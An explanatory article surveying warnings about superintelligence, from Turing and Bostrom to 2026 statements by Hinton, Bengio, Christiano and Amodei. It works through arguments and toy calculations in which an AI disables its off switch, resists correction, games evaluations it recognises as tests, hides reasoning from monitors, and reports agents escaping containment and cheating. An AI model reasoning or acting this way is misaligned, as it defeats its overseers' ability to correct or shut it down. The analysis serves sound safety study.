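# Warnings about superintelligence from AI researchers and technology company leaders

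## What superintelligence means and how the warnings began

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence that would greatly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, from mathematics and programming to persuasion and strategy. Many prominent AI researchers think that building it could end in catastrophe, possibly human extinction. The heads of several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, think so too. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all signed a public warning, though their companies have continued to build AI. Other similarly prominent researchers, of whom Yann LeCun is the best known, think the fear is misplaced.

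### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) calls the term "loosely defined", and people who use it disagree about which tasks count and whether to compare the AI with an ordinary worker or an expert.

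Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, said in remarks reported by MIT Sloan that he wants a way to ensure that AI systems smarter than people still do things that are "beneficial for us", in a world where some people want robot soldiers. An AI that obeys a dictator would meet the first definition of alignment but could still fail to do what Hinton wants.

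Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. Misalignment alone does not cause it. A chatbot that flatters its users against its developer's wishes is misaligned, but the developer can retrain or withdraw it. The worry about superintelligence is that a misaligned system might be capable enough to stop its developer from doing either.

P(doom), a half-joking use of probability notation, is a person's informal estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. These estimates do not all refer to the same event. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% for human extinction beside Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly". A permanent dictatorship would presumably count as really, really bad, so Amodei's higher number does not show that he is more pessimistic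 than Hinton. The estimates do not come from a formula either. Axios noted that, inside a lab, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

### Three definitions of the thing itself

Most discussions start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) defines a superintelligence as any mind whose cognitive performance far exceeds that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom also used another wording, which sets a higher standard of comparison, "the best current human minds", but applies it to only "many" domains. Wilks (2019), a computer scientist and critic of the book, noted that Bostrom himself concedes the vagueness. Neither wording requires a computer, and Bostrom considered enhanced human brains and well-organised groups of people as well as software. He allowed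 that an intellect might be super because it is faster, consists of many minds working together, or thinks better.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence. The preamble to its *Statement on Superintelligence* describes systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This excludes a system that only beats the average expert, or one that beats everyone but only at chess or protein folding. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses a looser definition, with "most cognitive tasks" instead of "essentially all". The difference matters because a system could outdo everyone at most tasks and still be poor at a few important ones, such as carrying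 a plan through months of setbacks.

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, repeated a definition from his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Powerful AI, on his account, has these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing.
- It has every interface that a person working remotely has, including the internet, and can order materials, direct experiments or give people instructions.
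- It works on its own at tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its developer can run millions of copies at once, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together.

Amodei's summary is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His definition requires less raw intellect than the Future of Life Institute's, since "most relevant fields" allows for weakness in some. But neither Bostrom's definition nor the institute's includes autonomy, speed or the number of copies, which make up most of Amodei's list. One copy of such a model might not be a superintelligence, but a few million copies cooperating at fifty times human speed might well be one under Bostrom's fast and collective categories. Forecasters who agree about everything could therefore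 give different dates for "powerful AI" and "superintelligence".

### Possible, near, dangerous

Warnings about superintelligence usually contain three claims, and it helps to pull them apart because the evidence for each is of a different kind.

The claim that superintelligence is *possible* is about what physics and engineering allow. The usual argument is that the human brain is a physical system, evolution produced it without foresight, and nobody has found a reason why human ability should be the upper limit.

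The claim that superintelligence is near is a forecast based mainly on trends. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document "scaling laws", the pattern in which AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks. Amodei argues that if the trend holds, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years, but he grants that it may not hold. Fortune (2026) reported his view that powerful AI might arrive in as little as one to two years. In the same sentence of the essay, he adds that it could also be "considerably further out".

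The claim that superintelligence is dangerous means that terrible things may follow if somebody builds it, so the claim could be true even if nobody ever does. Support for it comes from arguments about goals and incentives and, more recently, from the behaviour of existing models.

People hold these claims in nearly every combination. Someone who thinks superintelligence is possible and dangerous but a century away can treat it as a research topic rather than an emergency, while someone who thinks it is near and safe has good reason to hurry. The claim of danger also varies in strength. Amodei rejects the idea that misalignment is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", yet calls it a real risk with a measurable probability, so showing that doom is not inevitable does not refute his view. He thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully.

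The confusion does practical harm when people treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. When a model proves a hard theorem, people learn something about how near superintelligence is, but very little about whether a more capable successor would resist shutdown.

### From Turing to Bostrom

For six decades the warnings concerned possibility and danger. Hardly anyone who issued them thought the machines were close.

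Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, discussed the possibility of machines taking control in a talk for BBC radio, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951). He spent most of the talk arguing that machines could think. He imagined a machine that learns from experience under a schoolmaster who has two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. In the last paragraph, he assumed for the sake of argument that such machines exist and asked what would follow. He said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Turing gave no date, did not explain how the machines would take control beyond mentioning Samuel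 Butler's novel *Erewhon*, and proposed nothing to prevent it.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), explained how people could lose control of machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, started from draughts-playing programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He warned that "our effective control of our machines may be nullified" simply because people are too slow to understand what a machine is doing until it has finished. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt after it makes six months' worth of unsaleable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped it. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they need to make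 certain beforehand that the purpose they give it is the one they want, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner by pursuing exactly the objective he gave it. ABC News, looking back in 2026, did not quite capture this when it summed up Wiener's warning as one about intelligent machines that seek their own objectives. Wiener's argument also does not need superintelligence. He said explicitly that machines could outrun people at a task without exceeding them in intelligence.

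I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, differed from the others in that he began as an enthusiast. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opened with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." By ultraintelligent he meant able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in a Gizmodo excerpt from James Barrat's book about AI). Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People who quote the line often drop that condition, but the later warnings are about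 whether it can be met. Late in life, Good came to suspect that "survival" in his opening sentence should have been "extinction".

Bostrom developed these scattered remarks into a sustained argument in his 2014 book. He held that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine need not have humane aims. He also argued that agents with very different final goals would share intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, a claim known as instrumental convergence. He concluded that catastrophe was the likely default unless people solved the control problem first. He said his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Wilks complained that Bostrom had declared AI dangerous without any detailed diagnosis of its methods. He contrasted Bostrom with Joseph Weizenbaum, who had "at least" built the chatbot ELIZA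 before warning about it in the 1970s.

Three famous men then brought the idea to a wider public. Elon Musk recommended the book in August 2014 and wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That December, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In January 2015, Bill Gates wrote on Reddit that he was concerned about superintelligence and did not understand why some people were not. He expected machines to do many jobs before they became superintelligent, and thought the problem was some decades away. None of the three was an AI researcher, which made their warnings easy to dismiss.

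### 2023

What changed in 2023 was mostly the belief about nearness, and it changed among people who had built the technology.

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public language model, on 14 March 2023. In an open letter dated 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to ensure that systems following them were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute stressed that it was not asking for a halt to AI development in general.

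The letter warned first of propaganda and job losses, then of "nonhuman minds" that might outnumber and outsmart people, and of the loss of control of civilisation. The word "superintelligence" appears only in a footnote, as the title of Bostrom's book. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, and The Decoder also listed the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the language-model critic Gary Marcus and three researchers from DeepMind. The letter eventually received more than 31,000 signatures. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign, and no leading lab paused.

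News broke on 1 May that Hinton, then 75, had left Google. Prakash (2023) reported in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* that he regretted his life's work and found it hard to see how to stop "bad actors" from misusing it. His remark about timing probably mattered more. He had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, but he told the New York Times, "Obviously, I no longer think that" (quoted in DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*). Critics could not accuse him, as they could Hawking or Gates, of not knowing how the systems worked.

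Four weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. Its *Statement on AI Risk* said that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", and it put that danger in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio headed the signatories, followed by Hassabis, Altman and Amodei. Gates, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and senior academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed. LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's highest honour) with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted.

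People often cite this sentence as proof of what experts believe. Signers agreed only that AI poses some risk of human extinction, that the risk is large enough to be worth reducing, and that reducing it deserves the kind of worldwide priority given to pandemics and nuclear war. They gave no date and no probability, so a signer may think extinction very unlikely, much as one can treat nuclear war as a priority without expecting it. The sentence doesn't mention superintelligence or loss of control, and a person whose only fear is a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen could sign it sincerely. DW noted at the time that it named no remedy and no one responsible for providing one.

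That last gap partly explains the signatures. The pause letter contained a demand on the labs, and the three chief executives did not sign it. The statement contained no specific request, and they signed it within ten weeks of the letter's date. The Center for AI Safety kept the statement short to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks and to show experts how many of their colleagues shared it, though the executives' choice can also be read cynically. The statement achieved both aims, and after May 2023 the fear of extinction could no longer be described as confined to outsiders.

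### September 2026

The argument intensified again in the late summer of 2026. In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, within days of each other, that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic with a public warning that drew more than 110 million views on X. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) covered the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

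On Saturday 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and warned that a swarm of AI agents (systems that pursue a task over many steps without approval for each one) could take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Altman joined the call the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

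## Researchers who expect people to lose control of a superintelligence

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares all think that people could lose control of a superintelligence even if nobody who builds or uses it means any harm. They disagree a great deal about how likely this is. Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as close to certain, while Hinton's estimates imply that humanity will probably survive. But they rely on versions of the same argument, which has four premises:

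1. A system of almost any intelligence can have almost any goal.
2. Training does not reliably give a system the goal that its developers intended.
3. Whatever its goal, a capable agent usually does better if it stays switched on, gains resources and avoids interference.
4. A system much more capable than people could stop them from correcting it.

A "goal" here means whatever outcome a system steers towards when circumstances change, so even a thermostat has one. The argument does not require the system to be conscious or to resent anybody. If all four premises hold, whoever builds a superintelligence with current methods will probably get a system that has the wrong goal, a reason to keep it, and the ability to keep it.

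The claim that intelligence and goals are independent is conceptual, and people debate it with thought experiments. Whether training works is an empirical question. The claim that agents with different goals share intermediate aims is partly conceptual, and anyone can check that part with arithmetic, but whether real systems plan in the way the arithmetic assumes is an empirical question. The claim about a superintelligence defeating attempts to correct it is also empirical, but nobody has built such a system, so most of the support comes from analogies.

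A person can doubt most of this argument and still be worried. Someone might be certain that intelligence and goals are independent, but give each of the other three premises only a 50% chance of being true if the ones before it are. The chance that all of them are true is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, which is within Hinton's range of 10% to 20%.

### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom calls the idea that intelligence and goals are independent the orthogonality thesis, after the axes of a graph, because a point can move along one axis without moving along the other. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to reach a goal. For example, a chess program searches for moves that raise its score, and if a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the same search becomes good at finding moves that lose the game.

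At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Hinton said that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are two very different things (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes an example Hinton had given in September, in which someone asks an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system concludes that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one works out that people wanted less carbon dioxide to have a better world to live in.

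A superintelligence could understand what people meant without caring about it. Hinton said that more intelligence may make people safer if the systems' main concern is people's well-being. He thinks their main concern at present is "to achieve whatever goal you give them".

Some philosophers object that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and then do it. A defender of the thesis can agree that it would discover what is right but deny that it would necessarily act accordingly, since many swindlers know that fraud is wrong and commit it anyway.

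The thesis rules out only the assumption that intelligence guarantees good goals. It does not imply that goals are random, or that a model trained on centuries of human writing is as likely to have the goal of making paperclips as the goal of helping people flourish. The likelihood of a bad goal depends on how the model is trained.

### What training instils

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing a goal into it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used method that Christiano helped invent, people rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones.

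In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model can score well by trying to help people or by trying to look helpful to whoever is rating it. These goals lead to different behaviour only when the rater makes a mistake or cannot see what the model did, and in those cases the model that tries to look helpful scores higher. Field writes that Hinton and Christiano regard RLHF as a temporary "band-aid, not a cure".

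The problem is worse for AI agents. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that developers train agents "to get as much reward as they can". Such an agent may come to pursue something that merely correlates with reward, and may then undermine human control and hide what it has done because this helps it reach that goal. Researchers had long thought this possible in theory, and Christiano thinks the incidents of 2026 show that it is more than a theoretical possibility.

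Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the problem since long before current AI existed, describes AI systems as "grown" rather than "crafted". The episode notes for his podcast interview, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (Greenberg, 2025), also mention an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave more descendants, which at the time included wanting sex, sweet food and the good opinion of their neighbours. After people invented contraception, many still had these wants but did not have children. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI systems a similar but stranger mix of drives that nobody chose and that happened to earn high scores in training.

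The analogy is weak in one obvious respect, because developers can test a model and retrain it, whereas natural selection could not examine its products and change course. Retraining should fix any fault that shows up in a test. But Christiano warned in Toronto that AI systems can recognise a test and adjust to what they believe the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Retraining such a model could make it better at passing tests without changing how it behaves otherwise. We can learn more about this premise from experiments on real models than we can about any of the others.

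### The arithmetic of shutdown

An off switch illustrates instrumental convergence, Bostrom's claim about shared intermediate aims. Suppose an agent gains 10 points if it finishes its task and nothing otherwise, and there is a 20% chance that its operator will switch it off first. It can leave the switch alone, or it can disable it and lose 0.5 points for the effort and risk.

- If it leaves the switch alone, it expects 0.8 × 10 = 8.
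- If it disables the switch, it expects 10 − 0.5 = 9.5.

An agent that picks the option with the higher expected value disables the switch, even though it has no fear of death and its goal does not mention survival. The 10 could stand for curing a disease or sorting a spreadsheet. Hinton calls intermediate aims of this kind subgoals, and he thinks even a benevolent superintelligence would form them. Ma reported that Hinton expects such a system would often take control away from people simply because "that's the way to get stuff done".

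More generally, the agent disables the switch whenever the chance of shutdown multiplied by the value of the task exceeds the value it loses by disabling it. In the example, 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is more than 0.5. Developers can therefore discourage the agent by raising that loss above 2, for instance with monitoring and physical locks. This is sensible and probably works on weak systems, but a more capable agent can disable the same switch with less loss, so the locks have to improve as fast as the agent does.

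Developers could also try to compensate the agent for being interrupted. If it received a reward of *R* whenever its operator switched it off, leaving the switch alone would be worth 8 + 0.2*R*, which reaches 9.5 when *R* is 7.5. But if *R* rises above 10, the agent gets more from being switched off than from finishing the task, so it has a reason to provoke its operator into switching it off. The right reward is between 7.5 and 10 for this task but would differ for other tasks, and nobody knows how to build such a rule reliably into a neural network.

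The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it assumes an agent that knows about the switch, looks ahead, compares all its options by expected value, and cares about nothing except the task. A program that sorts a spreadsheet has none of these traits. The empirical part of instrumental convergence is how closely future AI systems will resemble this agent, and Amodei's main objection concerns that part.

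### Whether people could take back control

Hinton compares people overseeing a superintelligence to a five-year-old child supervising "an extremely tough adult", except that the difference in intelligence could be much greater. He says there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 the only example he could give was a baby controlling its mother, and that he proposed giving AI something like a maternal instinct. But a baby can't correct its mother's goals and does well because she already cares about it, so Hinton's proposal depends entirely on giving AI the right goals.

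In the lecture that Gibbs covered, Christiano described how people might fail to correct an AI system because they can't agree to shut it down, even though the off switch still works. He said a system working against a company or government could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other. If a government then tried to shut the system down, it could spread confusion. A person on the street might not know whether the problem was AI, or a government or technology company that was abusing it.

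The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer is more worried that people would not understand what they were approving. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) gives the example of judges who have to decide on bail after an opaque computer program labels a defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple program on a familiar question, he argues, people would find it hard to push back against a superhuman system's advice about an even more capable system. In the extreme case, a superintelligence might think in terms that people cannot grasp at all, and asking for their feedback would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. He does not claim that this will happen, but he complains that hardly anyone has worked out whether to expect it.

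*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, includes a takeover story with a similar element. Conitzer notes that the AI's thoughts drift into what is in effect a different language, so they get past safeguards that work by detecting bad thoughts.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys what experts have said about loss of control and finds a wide range of ways it could happen, not all of them sudden or violent. In some, a single system cooperates until it can seize power. In others, people hand over economic, political and social functions one by one until they no longer run anything important. An off switch would be of little use in the gradual version, because by then the economy would stop without the systems.

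A reasonable reply to all these analogies is that less intelligent people often control more intelligent ones. Shareholders dismiss brilliant executives, and voters remove politicians who are cleverer than they are. They rely on auditors, courts and police, who are roughly as capable as the people they restrain. People could try to oversee a superintelligence in the same way, using other AI systems as the auditors. Success would depend on whether those auditors are trustworthy, and if developers train them by the same methods as the superintelligence, the doubts about training apply to them too.

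Amodei, who rejects other parts of the argument, mostly accepts this one. He thinks that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, so for him the question is whether it would. He answers the objection that it would have no body by saying that it could take over existing robots and self-driving cars or build its own, and that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met.

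### Russell's off-switch game

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the basic mistake is giving machines fixed objectives. He and his colleagues studied an alternative in a simple model called the off-switch game, in which a robot is designed to satisfy a human's preferences but does not know exactly what they are.

The robot is considering an action that has some value *U* to the human. As far as the robot can tell, every value between −4 and 6 is equally likely. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait. The human knows *U* and is perfectly rational, so if the robot waits, the human permits the action when *U* is positive and switches the robot off when *U* is negative.

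- Acting at once yields the average of −4 and 6, which is 1.
- Waiting yields 1.8. There is a 60% chance that *U* is positive, and then it averages 3 and the human permits the action. There is a 40% chance that *U* is negative, and then the human's veto makes the result 0. So the robot expects 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8.

Bad actions come up 40% of the time and do an average harm of 2, so a veto that prevents them is worth 0.8 to the robot. The robot therefore leaves the off switch alone because doing so serves its own goal. If the human presses the switch, the robot learns that the action was a bad idea, which is useful to it. The agent in the earlier shutdown example was already sure that finishing its task was worth 10, so its operator's decision gave it no useful information and was only an obstacle.

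Russell therefore argues that developers should build machines that are uncertain about what people want and that treat people's actions, including attempts to switch the machines off, as evidence of their wishes.

The result depends on the human being right often enough. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, blocking good actions and permitting bad ones. Waiting is then worth 1.8 − 2.6*e*, while acting at once is worth 1. At an error rate of 10%, waiting is worth 1.54 and is still the better choice. Above about 31%, the robot does better by ignoring the human. A superintelligence might well conclude that people err that often on questions it understands and they do not.

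The robot's deference also depends on its remaining uncertain about what people want. Suppose it has watched people for long enough to be sure that *U* is between 2 and 6. Acting at once now yields 4. A perfectly rational human would permit every such action, so waiting also yields 4. If the human errs 10% of the time, waiting yields only 3.6, and the robot would rather go ahead or disable the switch. That does no harm if the robot is right about what people want. But if it has confidently learned a distorted version of their wishes, it stops deferring when people most need it to. This is a real possibility, because the robot is supposed to become more useful by learning about people.

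Finally, the robot in the game gets the same payoff as the human, which current training does not guarantee. Russell's result gives developers a goal but no method for reaching it from a large neural network. He acknowledged in *Human Compatible*, in a passage that Conitzer quotes, that researchers are "only just beginning to get a handle on" how to analyse even the simplest decision-making systems, let alone machines intelligent enough to design their successors. His case for changing course does not depend on a probability of doom, because if machines with fixed objectives become more dangerous as they become more capable, the design is bad at any level of risk.

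### How likely each of them thinks it is

Hinton's main reasons are the gap in intelligence and the subgoals that follow from almost any task. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report on his interview with the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026, he said that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity. He added that 1% would be silly and that nobody knows how to work out the chance. He now thinks the danger could arrive within ten years.

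In October he told the Guardian that the chance of extinction over the coming decades was 10% to 20%. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on that interview, includes his response to the complaint that the figure is unscientific. He said he was trying to convey that something extremely serious has a real chance of happening, not making a prediction. If someone told you that a car had a 10% chance of overturning, he said, you would not get in. So it would be a mistake to read much into the difference between his September and October figures.

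Bengio relies more on what AI agents have already done. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), he called recent cybersecurity incidents "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control". A few days later, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he listed agents that had escaped containment to cheat on tasks, tried to evade detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. He thinks autonomous agents are the central threat. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safe and trustworthy advanced AI. Canada and Germany have given it 300 million Canadian dollars, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

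Bengio came to this view late. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers, Bengio (2026) wrote that he had played down his colleagues' arguments because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that the risks were remote and that somebody else would fix them in time. After the release of ChatGPT, he found this too hard to keep up. Amadori and colleagues quote a 95% confidence interval he published for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which was 5 to 20 years.

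Christiano's statements need the most care because he gave several figures, under different conditions, within about two months. He led alignment research at OpenAI, later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. He has in mind a loss of control or a takeover. In Toronto, he defined this as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in such a takeover, but he would regard it as the end of human self-determination even if nobody died.

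| When he said it | Period | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026, board statement | Next year | 4% | All things considered |
| September 2026, board statement | Next three years | 15% | All things considered |
| November 2026, Toronto lecture | Next three years | "Something like a coin flip" | AI development continues as fast as possible |
| 16 November 2026, podcast | Next year | More like 10% than 1% | None stated |
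| 16 November 2026, podcast | Next year | Significantly more than 10% | Developers go full speed without precautions that slow them much |

His three-year estimates of 15% and 50% aren't directly comparable, because the 15% allows for the chance that companies or governments slow things down and the 50% assumes that they don't. His one-year estimate seems to have risen, though "more like 10% than 1%" is a loose phrase, and the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, makes it sound more exact than it was. According to Constantin, he changed his mind partly because OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. He also told Patel, in *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government* (2026), that there was maybe a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year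 unless development slowed. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board.

Christiano told the audience that for most people in the room, the most likely reason they will die is an AI accident. The subtitle of Wells's article, that AI "will probably kill most of us", is a stronger claim, because the most likely of dozens of causes of death can still account for a minority of deaths.

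Christiano is worried because AI agents are trained for reward and because AI may soon take over AI research, so that capabilities advance quickly while people are still working on alignment. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he wrote in his statement, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it." He thinks no current approach to alignment is more likely than not to work on a superintelligence, though better grading of AI behaviour should help for the next few generations of models. The statement marks a change in his tone. A commenter under it recalled that for years Christiano had been the leading voice for the view that alignment was relatively tractable, with Yudkowsky as the leading pessimist.

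Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic than he is. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states the outcome without hedging. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives its research scientists' view that if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, "the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe". The scientists would be uncomfortable ruling out such AI within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

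Yudkowsky and Soares limit this claim to AI built with something like today's methods and understanding. They do not think a safe superintelligence is impossible in principle. They differ from Hinton mostly in how they judge training. Hinton thinks training may fail to produce a system that cares about people, while they think it almost certainly will fail, because so few of the possible combinations of drives include wanting people to live well.

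### Whether the argument assumes a single-minded machine

Amodei thinks the pessimists have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He says they expect a model trained on many different tasks to notice that gaining power helps with nearly all of them, generalise the lesson, and then seek power in the real world at people's expense. He mainly objects that they assume AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it by judging every action purely by its results.

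Amodei says real models are messier. They pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations and characters, or "personas", as they learn to predict human writing, and later training mostly selects among these instead of building a new goal from nothing. Developers can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so it doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone.

Yudkowsky replies that the number of goals makes no difference. Writers use the example of a machine that wants only paperclips because it keeps the explanation short. In the shutdown example, the 10 could be the sum of a hundred small goals, all of which the agent would fail to achieve if it were off, and it would still compare 8 with 9.5. He also argues that a superintelligence with many goals would end up looking single-minded. It could fully satisfy some of them with few resources, then put everything left, which might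 be nearly everything there is, into whichever goal could still absorb more. His argument therefore doesn't assume that the superintelligence has only one goal.

The reply is right about the number of goals, but optimists can also use it. If one of the hundred wants were for people to live well, satisfying it might take a tiny fraction of a superintelligence's resources, and people might survive and even prosper without being in control. Pessimists answer that training would instil a distorted version of that want, which something other than actual, free people might satisfy better, so the dispute again depends on how well training works.

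Yudkowsky's reply is less successful against the other half of Amodei's complaint. It assumes a planner that judges actions purely by results, and Amodei doubts that training will produce one. Suppose the agent in the shutdown example has also learned to dislike resisting its operator, with a weight of 3. Disabling the switch now subtracts 3.5 from the value of the task instead of 0.5, so the agent expects 6.5 from doing so and leaves the switch alone. A trained habit like this would block the conclusion, at least for small tasks. But if the task is worth 100, leaving the switch alone yields 80 and disabling it yields 96.5, so a dislike of fixed size fails when the stakes are high. Developers would need something closer to an absolute refusal that survives further training and situations the model has never met.

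Pessimists expect such scruples to wear away, because training models to succeed at long, difficult tasks rewards whatever works. Amodei concedes that more capable models are more coherent over long periods. Neither side can settle the question by argument, because it depends on how a particular kind of training generalises, and Amodei is surely right that people have a poor record of predicting that from first principles.

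Amodei accepts a more moderate version of the worry, in which models develop strange behaviours for many reasons and some of those behaviours are persistent, focused and destructive. A model might have absorbed too many stories about AI rebellions. It might decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which the aim is to eliminate the other players. In none of these examples does the model seek power as a means to its goal, so Amodei's worry does not depend on instrumental convergence.

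## Those who fear superintelligence even if it obeys

Suppose researchers solve alignment, and a superintelligence does exactly what its operators tell it to do. Amodei thinks the world would still be in serious danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he imagines that his "country of geniuses", with a population of 50 million, appears in about 2027, and he asks what a national security adviser should worry about. He lists five risks:

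- **Autonomy.** The country might have hostile aims of its own.
- **Misuse for destruction.** It follows orders like a country of mercenaries, and terrorists hire some of its people.
- **Misuse for seizing power.** A dictator or a company controls it and uses it to dominate everyone else.
- **Economic disruption.** It trades peacefully, but it puts huge numbers of people out of work or concentrates wealth in a few hands.
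- **Indirect effects.** Science and daily life change so fast that something else goes wrong. People might alter human biology recklessly, become addicted to AI companions or lose their sense of purpose.

Only the autonomy risk requires AI to have goals its operators did not intend. Amodei adds that nothing in the essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood".

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* divides the danger into people weaponising AI and people losing control of it. It leaves out a danger that some economists and AI researchers take just as seriously, which is that AI could cause harm even if nobody intends it and every AI system does as it is told.

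### Expert help for people who want to kill

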